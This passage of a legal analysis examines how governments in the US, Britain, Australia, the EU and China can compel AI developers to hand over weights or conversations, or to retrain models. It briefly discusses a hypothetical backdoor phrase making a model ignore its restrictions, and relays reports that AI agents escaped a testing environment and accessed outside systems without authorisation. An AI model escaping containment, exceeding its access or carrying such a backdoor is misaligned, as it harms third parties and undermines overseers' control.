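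The case would be harder if the model itself contained evidence. For example, the smugglers might have paid Harrow to host a fine-tune trained on their delivery records that revealed those records only to people who gave a password. Harrow would then be much closer to the crime, and it would control the lock much as Apple did. But the police could seize the fine-tune's weights with a warrant and try to remove the lock themselves. Harrow might also still have the training files, which would be simpler to request. A judge would probably expect the police to try both before ordering Harrow's engineers to do anything.

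### Retraining under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is a stronger basis than the All Writs Act for an order to retrain a model. Rozenshtein regards the Apple dispute as the closest analogy, but points out that judges were sceptical there because the All Writs Act is procedural and does not itself authorize courts to make companies produce things. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to direct industry, so the argument is about how far that power extends.

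Federal regulation lets companies reject rated orders for items they don't supply or for "a service not performed". On its face, this lets a developer refuse an order for a model it has never made, unless the Commerce Department overrides the refusal. Commerce also wrote the rule and could amend it.

The government's best textual argument comes from the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a "critical technology item". Rozenshtein thinks officials could describe retraining Claude as this kind of development. The president would first have to designate advanced AI as a critical technology, and the government would have to treat a trained model as an item that uses it. Retraining would then be a service that the president could allocate on whatever conditions he thinks appropriate.

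The definition establishes that development work counts as a service, but that may not be enough to let the president make a company develop something it has chosen not to develop. James Baker's objection, that Congress would have clearly stated such a power, applies here too, although the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security read the Act more broadly. Rozenshtein is closer to Baker on retraining, because a retrained model looks to him like a new product.

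A developer's own sales could undermine this defence. If Harrow sells a fine-tuning service, officials can say that they are ordering a service it already sells, with different training examples. This would be a particular problem for Anthropic, which has already trained Claude Gov to refuse less. Anthropic could answer that it has never sold a model trained for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) supports that answer with the technical claim that trained safeguards shape how a model reasons, so removing them produces a fundamentally different system.

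The major questions doctrine would also help a developer here. Rozenshtein argues that the further a demand moves from priority access to existing products, the harder it is to defend under the doctrine. The government could reply that retraining one model for one department has little economic effect. Its opponents would point to the breadth of the power claimed, since officials who can order the removal of one trained refusal could arguably specify how any AI product must behave. Congress has never debated giving them that power.

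### Whether forced retraining compels speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. A developer could rely on it even if a statute clearly authorised the order. The argument has three premises:

1. A developer expresses itself when it decides what its model will and won't say.
2. An order to retrain the model forces the developer to express something it rejects.
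3. The government's interest in the retrained model isn't enough to justify doing so.

The best support for treating training choices as expression is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social networks moderate posts. Justice Kagan's majority opinion treated curating a main feed as expression, much like a newspaper editor's choice of articles. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for surveillance is also deciding what its product will produce. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the documents in which developers set out their models' values raises First Amendment problems. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, goes further, arguing that model output is itself speech.

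*Moody* also contains the main objection. The majority left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett joined the majority but doubted that a company is speaking when it leaves decisions to an AI system and its staff don't know the reasons for them. In May 2025, in a Florida case about a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Harrow would have a reasonable answer for a refusal it had planned, because its staff wrote down a rule against profiling private individuals and trained the model until it followed the rule. Its answer would be much weaker for habits the model picked up in training that nobody chose.

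Developers sometimes argue instead that the weights themselves are speech because they are a kind of code. This argument relies on *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code was protected expression, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Even if the opinion had stood, it would have covered only source code that people can read, and nobody learns an idea by reading a trillion weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build First Amendment protections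 into any scheme for licensing them.

That debate matters most when a government wants to stop a developer from publishing weights. A developer resisting an order to retrain a model can win its case even if it loses the debate, because it objects to what the government wants the model to do.

The claim that retraining compels expression is the most doubtful of the three. If Harrow trained a model for one police force, the public would never see the model's replies, and the officers reading them would not take them for Harrow's opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court held that law schools that had to admit military recruiters were not endorsing the recruiters' message. Prosecutors in the San Bernardino case answered Apple's speech argument similarly, saying that Apple could express whatever it liked in the code as long as the software worked.

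Harrow could cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. She objected to creating the work, and the Court didn't require her to show that guests would think she approved of the wedding. An order to retrain the model might require Harrow's engineers to write hundreds of sample replies in which it profiles strangers, which would be compelled writing in a fairly literal sense. But a court could treat those replies as a technical part of training rather than as speech, since only the training program will ever use them.

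Whether the government's interest justifies the order depends largely on how strictly a judge reviews it. If the judge treats the order as compelling speech based on its content, the government must normally show that it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Courts accept that national security is a compelling interest and often defer to officials about what it requires. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban training members of a terrorist group, even in peaceful methods. The government would have more trouble explaining why it needed this particular company. In February 2026 the Pentagon had other developers willing to accept its terms, so it could have bought a model without making anyone retrain one. If a judge instead saw the order as regulating what software does, the government would face a more lenient test and would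 probably win.

The argument is much stronger against an order that changes the model everyone uses. If the government made Harrow train its public chatbot to defend a government policy, or to stop criticising one, millions of readers would get the government's preferred answers under Harrow's name. The government could rely little on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* to defend such an order.

### British technical capability notices

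British ministers have an explicit power to order companies to build things. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to be able to help with surveillance when a warrant later arrives. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance decisions, must approve it. Computer Weekly quotes the Home Office as saying that notices give no direct access to data, because officials still need a warrant or authorisation for each target.

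*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* list what a notice may require. An operator may have to "provide, modify, test, develop or maintain" whatever systems it needs to intercept communications. It may have to start supplying a target's messages within one working day, and to supply them as near to real time as is reasonably practicable. It may also have to be able to intercept the messages of up to one in 10,000 of its British users at once, which would be 500 people for a chatbot with five million British users. Where reasonably practicable, the operator must also be able to remove encryption it applied itself. It may have to tell the Home Secretary about new services it is developing.

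Before giving a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users. Once the notice is given, section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the company to comply and to keep the notice's existence secret unless she permits disclosure. A notice lapses after two years unless she renews it or adds to it. The company can ask for a review, but since a 2024 amendment it may not make changes during the review that would weaken its existing ability to help.

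Apple's dispute with the Home Office is the only one of these cases that the public has been able to follow. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the data. In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that, according to court papers, the notice required Apple to provide access to data stored with the feature, and that it covered users worldwide.

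The Washington Post revealed the notice that February, and Apple withdrew the feature from Britain. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, infers that Apple complied by doing this. Once British users could no longer lock Apple out of their data, it didn't have to build a way in. But withdrawing the feature in Britain could not have satisfied a notice that covered users elsewhere. Apple also challenged the Home Office in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance.

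American officials objected strongly because the notice covered Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times then reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September. Press accounts suggest the later order covered only British users. In October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim, citing a change in circumstances.

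Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. The Home Office still would not admit that there was a notice. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges who heard the case, rejected that position on 19 November and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. They inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief newspapers about it. The government had also let Apple discuss the matter with the US vice-president and attorney general, but not with Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, adds that the judges noticed that anyone could find out about the notice by asking Google's chatbot.

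The contents of the notice remain secret, and the tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple will argue that the power doesn't extend to interception outside Britain and can't be used to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The government has told reporters that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has had for years. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), new British users still could not switch on Advanced Data Protection on 21 November.

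Most AI developers can read their users' chats, so a notice would change little for them at present. But if a developer wanted to offer chats it could not read, the Home Secretary could order it to keep the encryption keys. The developer would have a good defence against such an order if Apple wins its argument about security.

### How far the British power reaches AI models

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* defines an operator broadly enough to cover most chatbot companies. The definition includes anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in Britain, wherever the company is based. The Act also defines communication to include signals "between a person and a thing", which fits a person typing to a model. A small developer would escape most of the duties, because *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* do not allow the duties on interception or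 hacking devices to be imposed on companies that serve 10,000 people or fewer.

But every duty in the regulations relates to intercepting communications, obtaining data about them, or interfering with equipment, which is the Act's term for hacking. A notice could make Harrow keep the ability to copy a suspect's chats, but not train a model that profiles strangers for the police, because analysing messages the police already have is not a way of obtaining them.

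The hacking duties come closest to an order for a modified model. Suppose a suspect has given Harrow's AI agent access to the files on a laptop. A notice could require Harrow to be able to send that suspect a changed version of the agent that secretly copies the files to the police. The regulations cover developing systems for this purpose, but officials would still need a warrant to use the changed version. The Home Secretary would have difficulty enforcing the notice against Harrow in California, because the Act lets her take companies abroad to court over notices connected with interception and communications data, but not over those connected with hacking.

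The related power to issue national security notices, in section 252 of the Act, may matter more to developers with offices in Britain, such as Google DeepMind. These notices require an operator in Britain to take whatever steps the Home Secretary considers necessary for national security, which can include providing services that help an intelligence agency work more effectively. A Judicial Commissioner must also approve the notices. Officials could argue that a less restrictive model for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is such a service. The developer would object that Parliament had telephone and internet companies in mind. That objection would be weaker than Apple's, because section 252 does not limit the required steps to a list of permitted duties. The secrecy rules also apply to these notices, so the public might not know about a dispute over one.

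### Australia's three instruments

Australia's Assistance and Access Act, passed in December 2018, gives agencies three instruments, which differ mainly in whether a company can refuse and whether it has to build anything.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | The head of a police or intelligence agency | Asks for help, including new capabilities; the company may refuse |
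| Technical assistance notice | The head of the domestic intelligence agency or of a police or anti-corruption agency | Requires help that the company can already give |
| Technical capability notice | The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | Requires the company to build a new ability to help |

Australia's two compulsory notices correspond closely to assistance orders and build orders. When the law passed, companies that disobeyed a notice faced fines of about A$10 million. Unauthorised disclosure can lead to five years in prison. The notices must relate to national security or to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and they can't replace a warrant where the law requires one. Police used only the voluntary request in the first two years for which the government published figures.

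An AI developer would find it hard to argue that the Australian law doesn't apply to it, because the law covers anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia, and many of the companies that write software for such services. Its list of things that agencies can demand is also wider than Britain's, and includes modifying a service and helping to develop or modify "a technology or capability". The Attorney-General could fairly argue that an analytical model for investigating arms smugglers is a capability, and that retraining Harrow's standard model would develop it. Harrow could answer that the list is about access to communications and devices. Parliament did debate it in those terms in 2018, but the wording is broader. The order would still have to be reasonable, proportionate and technically feasible.

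### Whether a weakened fine-tune is a systemic weakness

Australia's Parliament added a safeguard to the law, mainly to protect encryption. A notice cannot require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, or stop it from fixing one. The law defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology, excluding a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Even a selective weakness is unlawful if it would probably endanger the security of other people's information. A technical capability notice also cannot require a company to build a new ability to remove electronic protection.

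If the Attorney-General ordered Harrow to train a version of its model that profiles people on request, and to install it on one agency's machines, Harrow's other customers would still use the standard model. That makes it hard to say that the weakness affects a whole class of technology. The exception for selective weaknesses doesn't quite fit either, because it was written for a suspect's phone or account, and here the weakened technology belongs to the police.

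Harrow would have a more basic problem, because the ban applies only to electronic protection and a court could decide that a trained refusal doesn't qualify. The ban would then not apply, however many people the change affected. The law describes electronic protection as including encryption and authentication, which keep people out of data. A refusal to profile someone instead limits what the model will do with data the user already has.

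Harrow could argue that the fine-tuned model might leak and that criminals could use it to attack other people's accounts. The law covers a material risk that outsiders will gain access to otherwise secure information. This argument would be persuasive for a model trained to break into computers, but the link between a leak and stolen data looks remote if the model only reads and summarises messages.

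The answer changes if Harrow has to put the weakness in the model that everyone uses. An agency might ask for a secret phrase that makes the standard model ignore its restrictions, to save Harrow the cost of running a separate version. Anyone who discovered the phrase could use it. If the phrase also made the model reveal other customers' files or conversations, it would be a systemic weakness under almost any interpretation of the term. If the phrase only switched off refusals, Harrow would again have to persuade a court that refusals count as electronic protection.

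The Attorney-General must normally consult a company for at least 28 days before giving it a technical capability notice. During that time, Harrow could ask for a technical expert and a retired judge to assess whether the notice would break the ban. The Attorney-General must take their report into account but doesn't have to follow it.

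## Regulators' powers to inspect and test models

Regulators usually need a model for a narrower purpose than the police or the army do. To find out whether Harrow's model can break into a bank's computers, regulators have to run it or trust Harrow's own tests. An intelligence agency that wanted to use the model to break into banks would also have to run it, so the two cases can look identical when officials first get access. They differ in what the law lets officials do next.

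A law can keep inspectors from using a model for other purposes by limiting what they may do with it and requiring them to delete whatever they collect. It can also assign inspections to a body that has no other use for the model. The European Union has done some of each. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) has a central role in testing, and it has many other uses for a model that can break into computers.

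### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates particular uses of AI and also "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, and providers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon.

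Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to check a provider's compliance. The Commission doesn't need a judge's approval and only has to state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines.

"Any additional information" could include some users' conversations. If Harrow told the AI Office that it catches most people who ask its model about nerve agents, officials could reasonably ask to see chats it had flagged. But *Article 78* limits officials to data that is "strictly necessary" for their task, and a request for every German user's history would fail that test.

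Article 92 covers access to the model itself. The AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

A provider that refuses to hand over documents or give access risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

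Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act don't let officials enter an office and take files, so a provider could refuse access and pay a fine. It might also lose the European market. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

### Enforcement since August 2026

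The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

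The EU AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about specific incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations without authorisation. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

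Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents. A developer could argue that its duties begin when it places a model on the EU market, and that it hasn't yet done so with a model still in testing. The Commission could reply that the Act requires providers to manage risks throughout a model's development.

All the steps reported so far are requests for information. The European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice", so it may not formally demand access to a model for some time.

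### Whether "source code" includes weights

Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send prompts to it, "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, and they aren't source code in the usual sense of instructions that programmers write and can read. The Act refers to weights by name elsewhere, in its exemption for open-source models, so its drafters evidently distinguished them from source code.

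*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, clarifies that the Commission can demand access to a model's weights. It lists "access to source code" and "access to model weights" separately, along with access to the machines that host the model. Weights therefore do not count as source code, but as another "appropriate technical means" of access.

Article 92 authorises the Commission to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations. If those arrangements included access to weights, a provider could argue in the EU courts that they created a new power. I doubt that argument would succeed, because the word "including" shows that source code is only one example of the access the Commission may request. Some evaluations also can't be done well through an API. For example, checking whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability may require examining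 its internal workings.

### Inspection without a copy

Inspectors could access the weights without receiving a copy, by doing all their work on Harrow's machines. The regulation requires the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of access in each decision, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and for the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using the model. Developers often keep an internal version of a model with few or no trained refusals, to measure what it could do without them. If Harrow's staff can use such a version, the Commission probably can too.

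The regulation gives much less support to an order to build a modified model. It forbids technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and an inspector might argue that a model's refusals are such a constraint. Harrow could answer that the refusals are part of the model under evaluation, and that a right of access to the model doesn't include a right to have Harrow retrain it.

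The regulation also lets the Commission make a provider switch off logs that record what the inspectors do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass. But without logs, Harrow would find it harder to discover that an inspector had copied the weights or used the model for something else.

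### Confidentiality and reuse in the EU

Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, keep what they collect secure, and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The outside experts must accept the same duties and follow security protocols of their own. When choosing them, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months.

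These rules should stop the Commission from using Harrow's model for its own work, since Article 92 authorises access only for evaluation. This ban is implicit, whereas EU competition law states that the Commission may use information from its investigations only for the purpose for which it was acquired.

Article 78 also has exceptions. It doesn't affect companies' duties to supply information under national criminal law, so Harrow couldn't use it to resist a French prosecutor's demand. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Sharing a copy of the weights would be riskier than sharing a test report, which is another reason for inspectors not to copy the weights.

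### High-risk systems

Separate rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. National market surveillance authorities, which check product safety, enforce most of these rules. Article 74 gives them full access to a system's documentation and to the data sets its provider used for training and testing, as far as their work requires.

Under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, authorities can see source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after tests based on the provider's data and documents have failed to settle this. Article 74 doesn't mention weights. An authority could cite the EU's general product safety powers, which let it obtain samples of a product and reverse-engineer them. A provider would reply that it makes no sense for those powers to give officials the weights more easily than Article 74 gives them the code.

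This dispute is not yet urgent, because an amending law has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Executive Order 14409

In the United States, testing relies on agreements with developers instead of a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, access to major models before and after release. President Trump later gave intelligence and security agencies a larger role in testing when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026.

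The order tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry had wanted 14.

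The order doesn't define "access". A developer could comply by letting officials query the model through an interface, but any classified test questions they sent to the company's servers would be exposed to the company. The NSA therefore has a reason to want the model on its own machines, and Harrow would then depend much more on the terms of the agreement.

Those terms are the main protection against reuse. The order calls for appropriate requirements on confidentiality, security, use and nondisclosure, but it creates no rights a company can enforce in court. So Harrow would need a contract forbidding the NSA to keep the model or run it for intelligence work. Three days after signing the order, President Trump directed agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national-security staff, so some of the people testing Harrow's model may work alongside people who want to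 use it.

Even a strict contract might not cover the security flaws a model finds during testing. If the NSA tests a model on real software, it may end up with a list of flaws in that software, which are valuable to an agency that hacks foreign computers. The order sets up a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs, but it does not require testers to report everything the model finds.

### Voluntary on paper

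Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Representative Don Beyer complained that companies could therefore still release powerful models without meaningful review, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had previously chosen those early users themselves. The White House, however, maintained that participation was voluntary.

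The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that it was still unclear which models it covered.

Critics use the word "licensing" because developers have reasons to wait for approval even though no law requires it. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models ten days after the president signed the order. Section 3(c) does not protect against that kind of action, because it limits only what section 3 authorises. TechTarget also doubts that review will be voluntary in practice for companies that want federal contracts.

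The label fits a company like Harrow if it sells to the government and restricts its newest model to selected partners. It fits less well if the company has no federal business, though it would still have to worry about export controls. Beyer's and Conner's complaints can both be right, since officials may have a lot of influence over a release without any duty to review it properly.

### Bills that would make testing compulsory

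Four proposals in Congress would replace some of this with legal duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the most explicit about what officials could obtain. Developers of the largest models would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and supply materials on request, including code, training data and model weights. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

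The Energy Department could easily find other uses for weights it received for testing, because it owns Los Alamos, which already runs an OpenAI model for nuclear weapons research. The bill would also require the department to develop options for government control of superintelligent AI, including nationalisation. A developer would want any version that passed to limit the department's use of the weights to testing.

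Three proposals from 2026 would put a regulator in the Commerce Department instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the news outlet Transformer, describes all three as setting up evaluations and letting the government block dangerous models. They differ in how officials would get to see a model:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would provide for evaluations without setting binding federal safety standards.
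- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The regulator could then withhold approval until it had the access it wanted.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI approach offers the best chance of thorough testing without giving the government a copy of the model, because evaluators could examine the weights, internal versions and safety records at Harrow's offices. But the evaluators might become too friendly with the company, a familiar problem with resident bank inspectors. None of the four proposals is law, and any that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

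### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can already order companies to file written reports about their business under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

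The FTC asked how the companies test for harm to children, make money from users' engagement, and use or share personal information from conversations. A company can answer these questions about its practices largely with explanations and figures, without handing over its model.

If the FTC suspected deception, it could issue a civil investigative demand for documents and other material, and weights might be relevant to a false claim about how a model works. Chatbot conversations would be harder to get. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, as Pfefferkorn argues, the practice of requiring a warrant for contents would extend to those conversations, and the FTC can't apply for criminal search warrants itself.

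The FTC generally may not publish trade secrets, but it can share confidential material with other law enforcement agencies that promise to protect it. It can also use what it learns in a section 6(b) study to begin an investigation, so a company should assume that prosecutors may eventually read the report it submits.

### China's filing system

China tests many models before the public can use them. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI services. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details with the regulator. In practice this requirement covers most general chatbots. The rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

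A technical standard from 2024 sets out how companies should test their own models. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, on topics ranging from discrimination to challenges to the political system. Reviewers check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

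Officials then test the models themselves. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials put batches of questions to the models. An employee of one company described a team from the regulator working in its conference room. The company had failed at first and spent months making changes. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

The regulator mainly obtains documents, lists of blocked keywords, test questions and a way to use the model. The interim rules also require companies to explain their training data and algorithms during inspections and to give "necessary" technical and data support. The published procedure does not require companies to routinely deposit weights with the regulator.

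China's approval system regularly leads companies to modify their models. A Chinese regulator can withhold permission until Harrow retrains its model, whereas an American court would have to decide whether it could order the retraining. The company makes the changes itself, and every user gets the altered version.

### The duty to assist Chinese intelligence

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much broader. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the help they need. Neither article limits that help to communications or existing products, so as written the duty could extend to handing over weights and conversations or training a special model.

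Lawyers have argued about its reach since Western governments began to consider banning equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, which concluded that Chinese law did not authorise the government to make manufacturers install spyware or backdoors. On this reading, the words "in accordance with the law" mean that an agency needs a specific power from another statute.

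Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, criticised that opinion in 2019 for focusing on what the statutes permit. He doubted that Chinese officials would treat those limits as binding or that a company could rely on a court to enforce them. Jeremy Daum, who translates and analyses Chinese legislation, argued in 2024 that foreign commentators exaggerate how much the law added. The wording is vague, but the Chinese state could pressure companies before 2017 and still could if it repealed the law.

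Clarke and Daum disagree less than they first appear to, and together they are more persuasive than the Zhong Lun opinion. A Chinese developer could credibly argue that Article 7 doesn't require it to retrain a model for an intelligence agency, but it would have much more trouble finding a court that would hear the argument and protect it afterwards. This doesn't prove that the agencies have made such a demand, and because of the secrecy duty, outsiders would probably not hear about one.

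### The powers compared

The table covers powers already in force, along with the voluntary American arrangement.

| Power | Weights | Users' conversations | Modified model | Form of access | Limits on reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Yes, if the evaluation needs them | Only what is strictly necessary | Probably an existing internal version; doubtful for a new one | Anything from an API to employee-level access | Evaluation purposes, secrecy, deletion |
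| EU, high-risk systems | Unclear | No express power | No express power | Documents, data sets and, as a last resort, source code | Secrecy, deletion |
| Executive Order 14409 | By agreement | Not part of the order | By agreement | Up to 30 days' early access | Unpublished terms |
| FTC section 6(b) orders | Unlikely | Information about how companies use them | No | Written reports | Trade secret protection, but other agencies may see the material |
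| China's filing system | Not routinely | No routine demand | Companies change models to pass | Documents, test questions, use of the model | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | Whatever help the agencies need | General duties to act lawfully, with little outside review |

The limits on reuse in the last column have almost no effect once a developer has published its weights, as many leading Chinese companies and some American ones have.

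## Export controls and conflicting orders from different countries

An AI developer with users, staff and servers in several countries has to obey several governments, and one of them may order what another forbids. Legislators have partly solved this problem for users' data, which they have been working on since a dispute over emails stored in Dublin. The main rules for model weights are export controls. American officials have changed theirs repeatedly since January 2025, and China now proposes to extend its own.

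### Emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant under the Stored Communications Act for an email account that investigators had linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States. But the messages were in Dublin, because Microsoft stored mail near the country where each user claimed to live. The company refused to retrieve the messages, arguing that an American warrant has no force in Ireland.

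The government replied that nobody needed to go to Ireland, since a Microsoft employee in the United States could copy the messages. American courts had long used subpoenas to make companies produce papers from foreign branches, and the government said this warrant worked the same way. Two judges agreed, but in July 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for Microsoft. It reasoned that the Act's main purpose was to protect privacy, and that the intrusion would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would collect the messages. Congress had not clearly applied the Act abroad, so the warrant could not reach the messages there.

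That rule was hard to apply to a company like Google, which splits files into pieces and moves them between countries automatically. A file could leave the country after a judge signed the warrant but before the company searched for it. The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018, but Congress changed the law a month later and the Court dropped the case as moot.

### The CLOUD Act

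Congress responded with the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. An American warrant can therefore reach French users' chats that Harrow stores in Frankfurt, as long as its Californian staff can retrieve them. Harrow might lack control of the chats if an independent European company ran the service and held the only encryption keys. A Harrow subsidiary would offer much less protection, because a parent company can usually tell its subsidiary what to do.

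In September 2025 an Ontario judge ordered the French hosting company OVHcloud to give Canadian police subscriber data from servers in France, Britain and Australia, although French officials had warned the company that obeying would break French law.

The CLOUD Act applies only to providers covered by the Stored Communications Act, so it again matters whether a chatbot company is one. If Harrow is not, investigators could fall back on the older rule about subpoenas. Under that rule, courts fined the Bank of Nova Scotia more than $1.8 million in the 1980s for being slow to give a Florida grand jury records from its Caribbean branches, where secrecy laws protected them. European users would be especially exposed. An American whose chats fell outside the Stored Communications Act could still rely on the Fourth Amendment, but a French user in France probably could not, because in *United States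 v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) the Supreme Court refused its protection to a Mexican citizen whose homes in Mexico American agents had searched.

The CLOUD Act also made it easier for some foreign police to get data from American companies. The Stored Communications Act bars providers from giving the contents of messages to foreign governments, so French police, for example, normally have to ask the US Justice Department, under a treaty, to obtain an American warrant. A presidential review group found in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average. The CLOUD Act lets the United States sign executive agreements that lift the ban for trusted countries, whose police can then send orders straight to the company. The orders must concern serious crime, identify a particular person or account, and not target Americans or anyone in the United States. An agreement only lifts the American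 ban, and any duty to comply comes from the other country's law.

Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The Justice Department told Congress that Britain had sent American providers 20,142 requests in about two years, nearly all under its surveillance law and mostly for live interception. American officials had sent 63 requests to British providers, a gap to be expected because most large providers are American. The European Union began negotiating an agreement in 2019 but had not reached one by the end of 2025.

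### The EU's production orders

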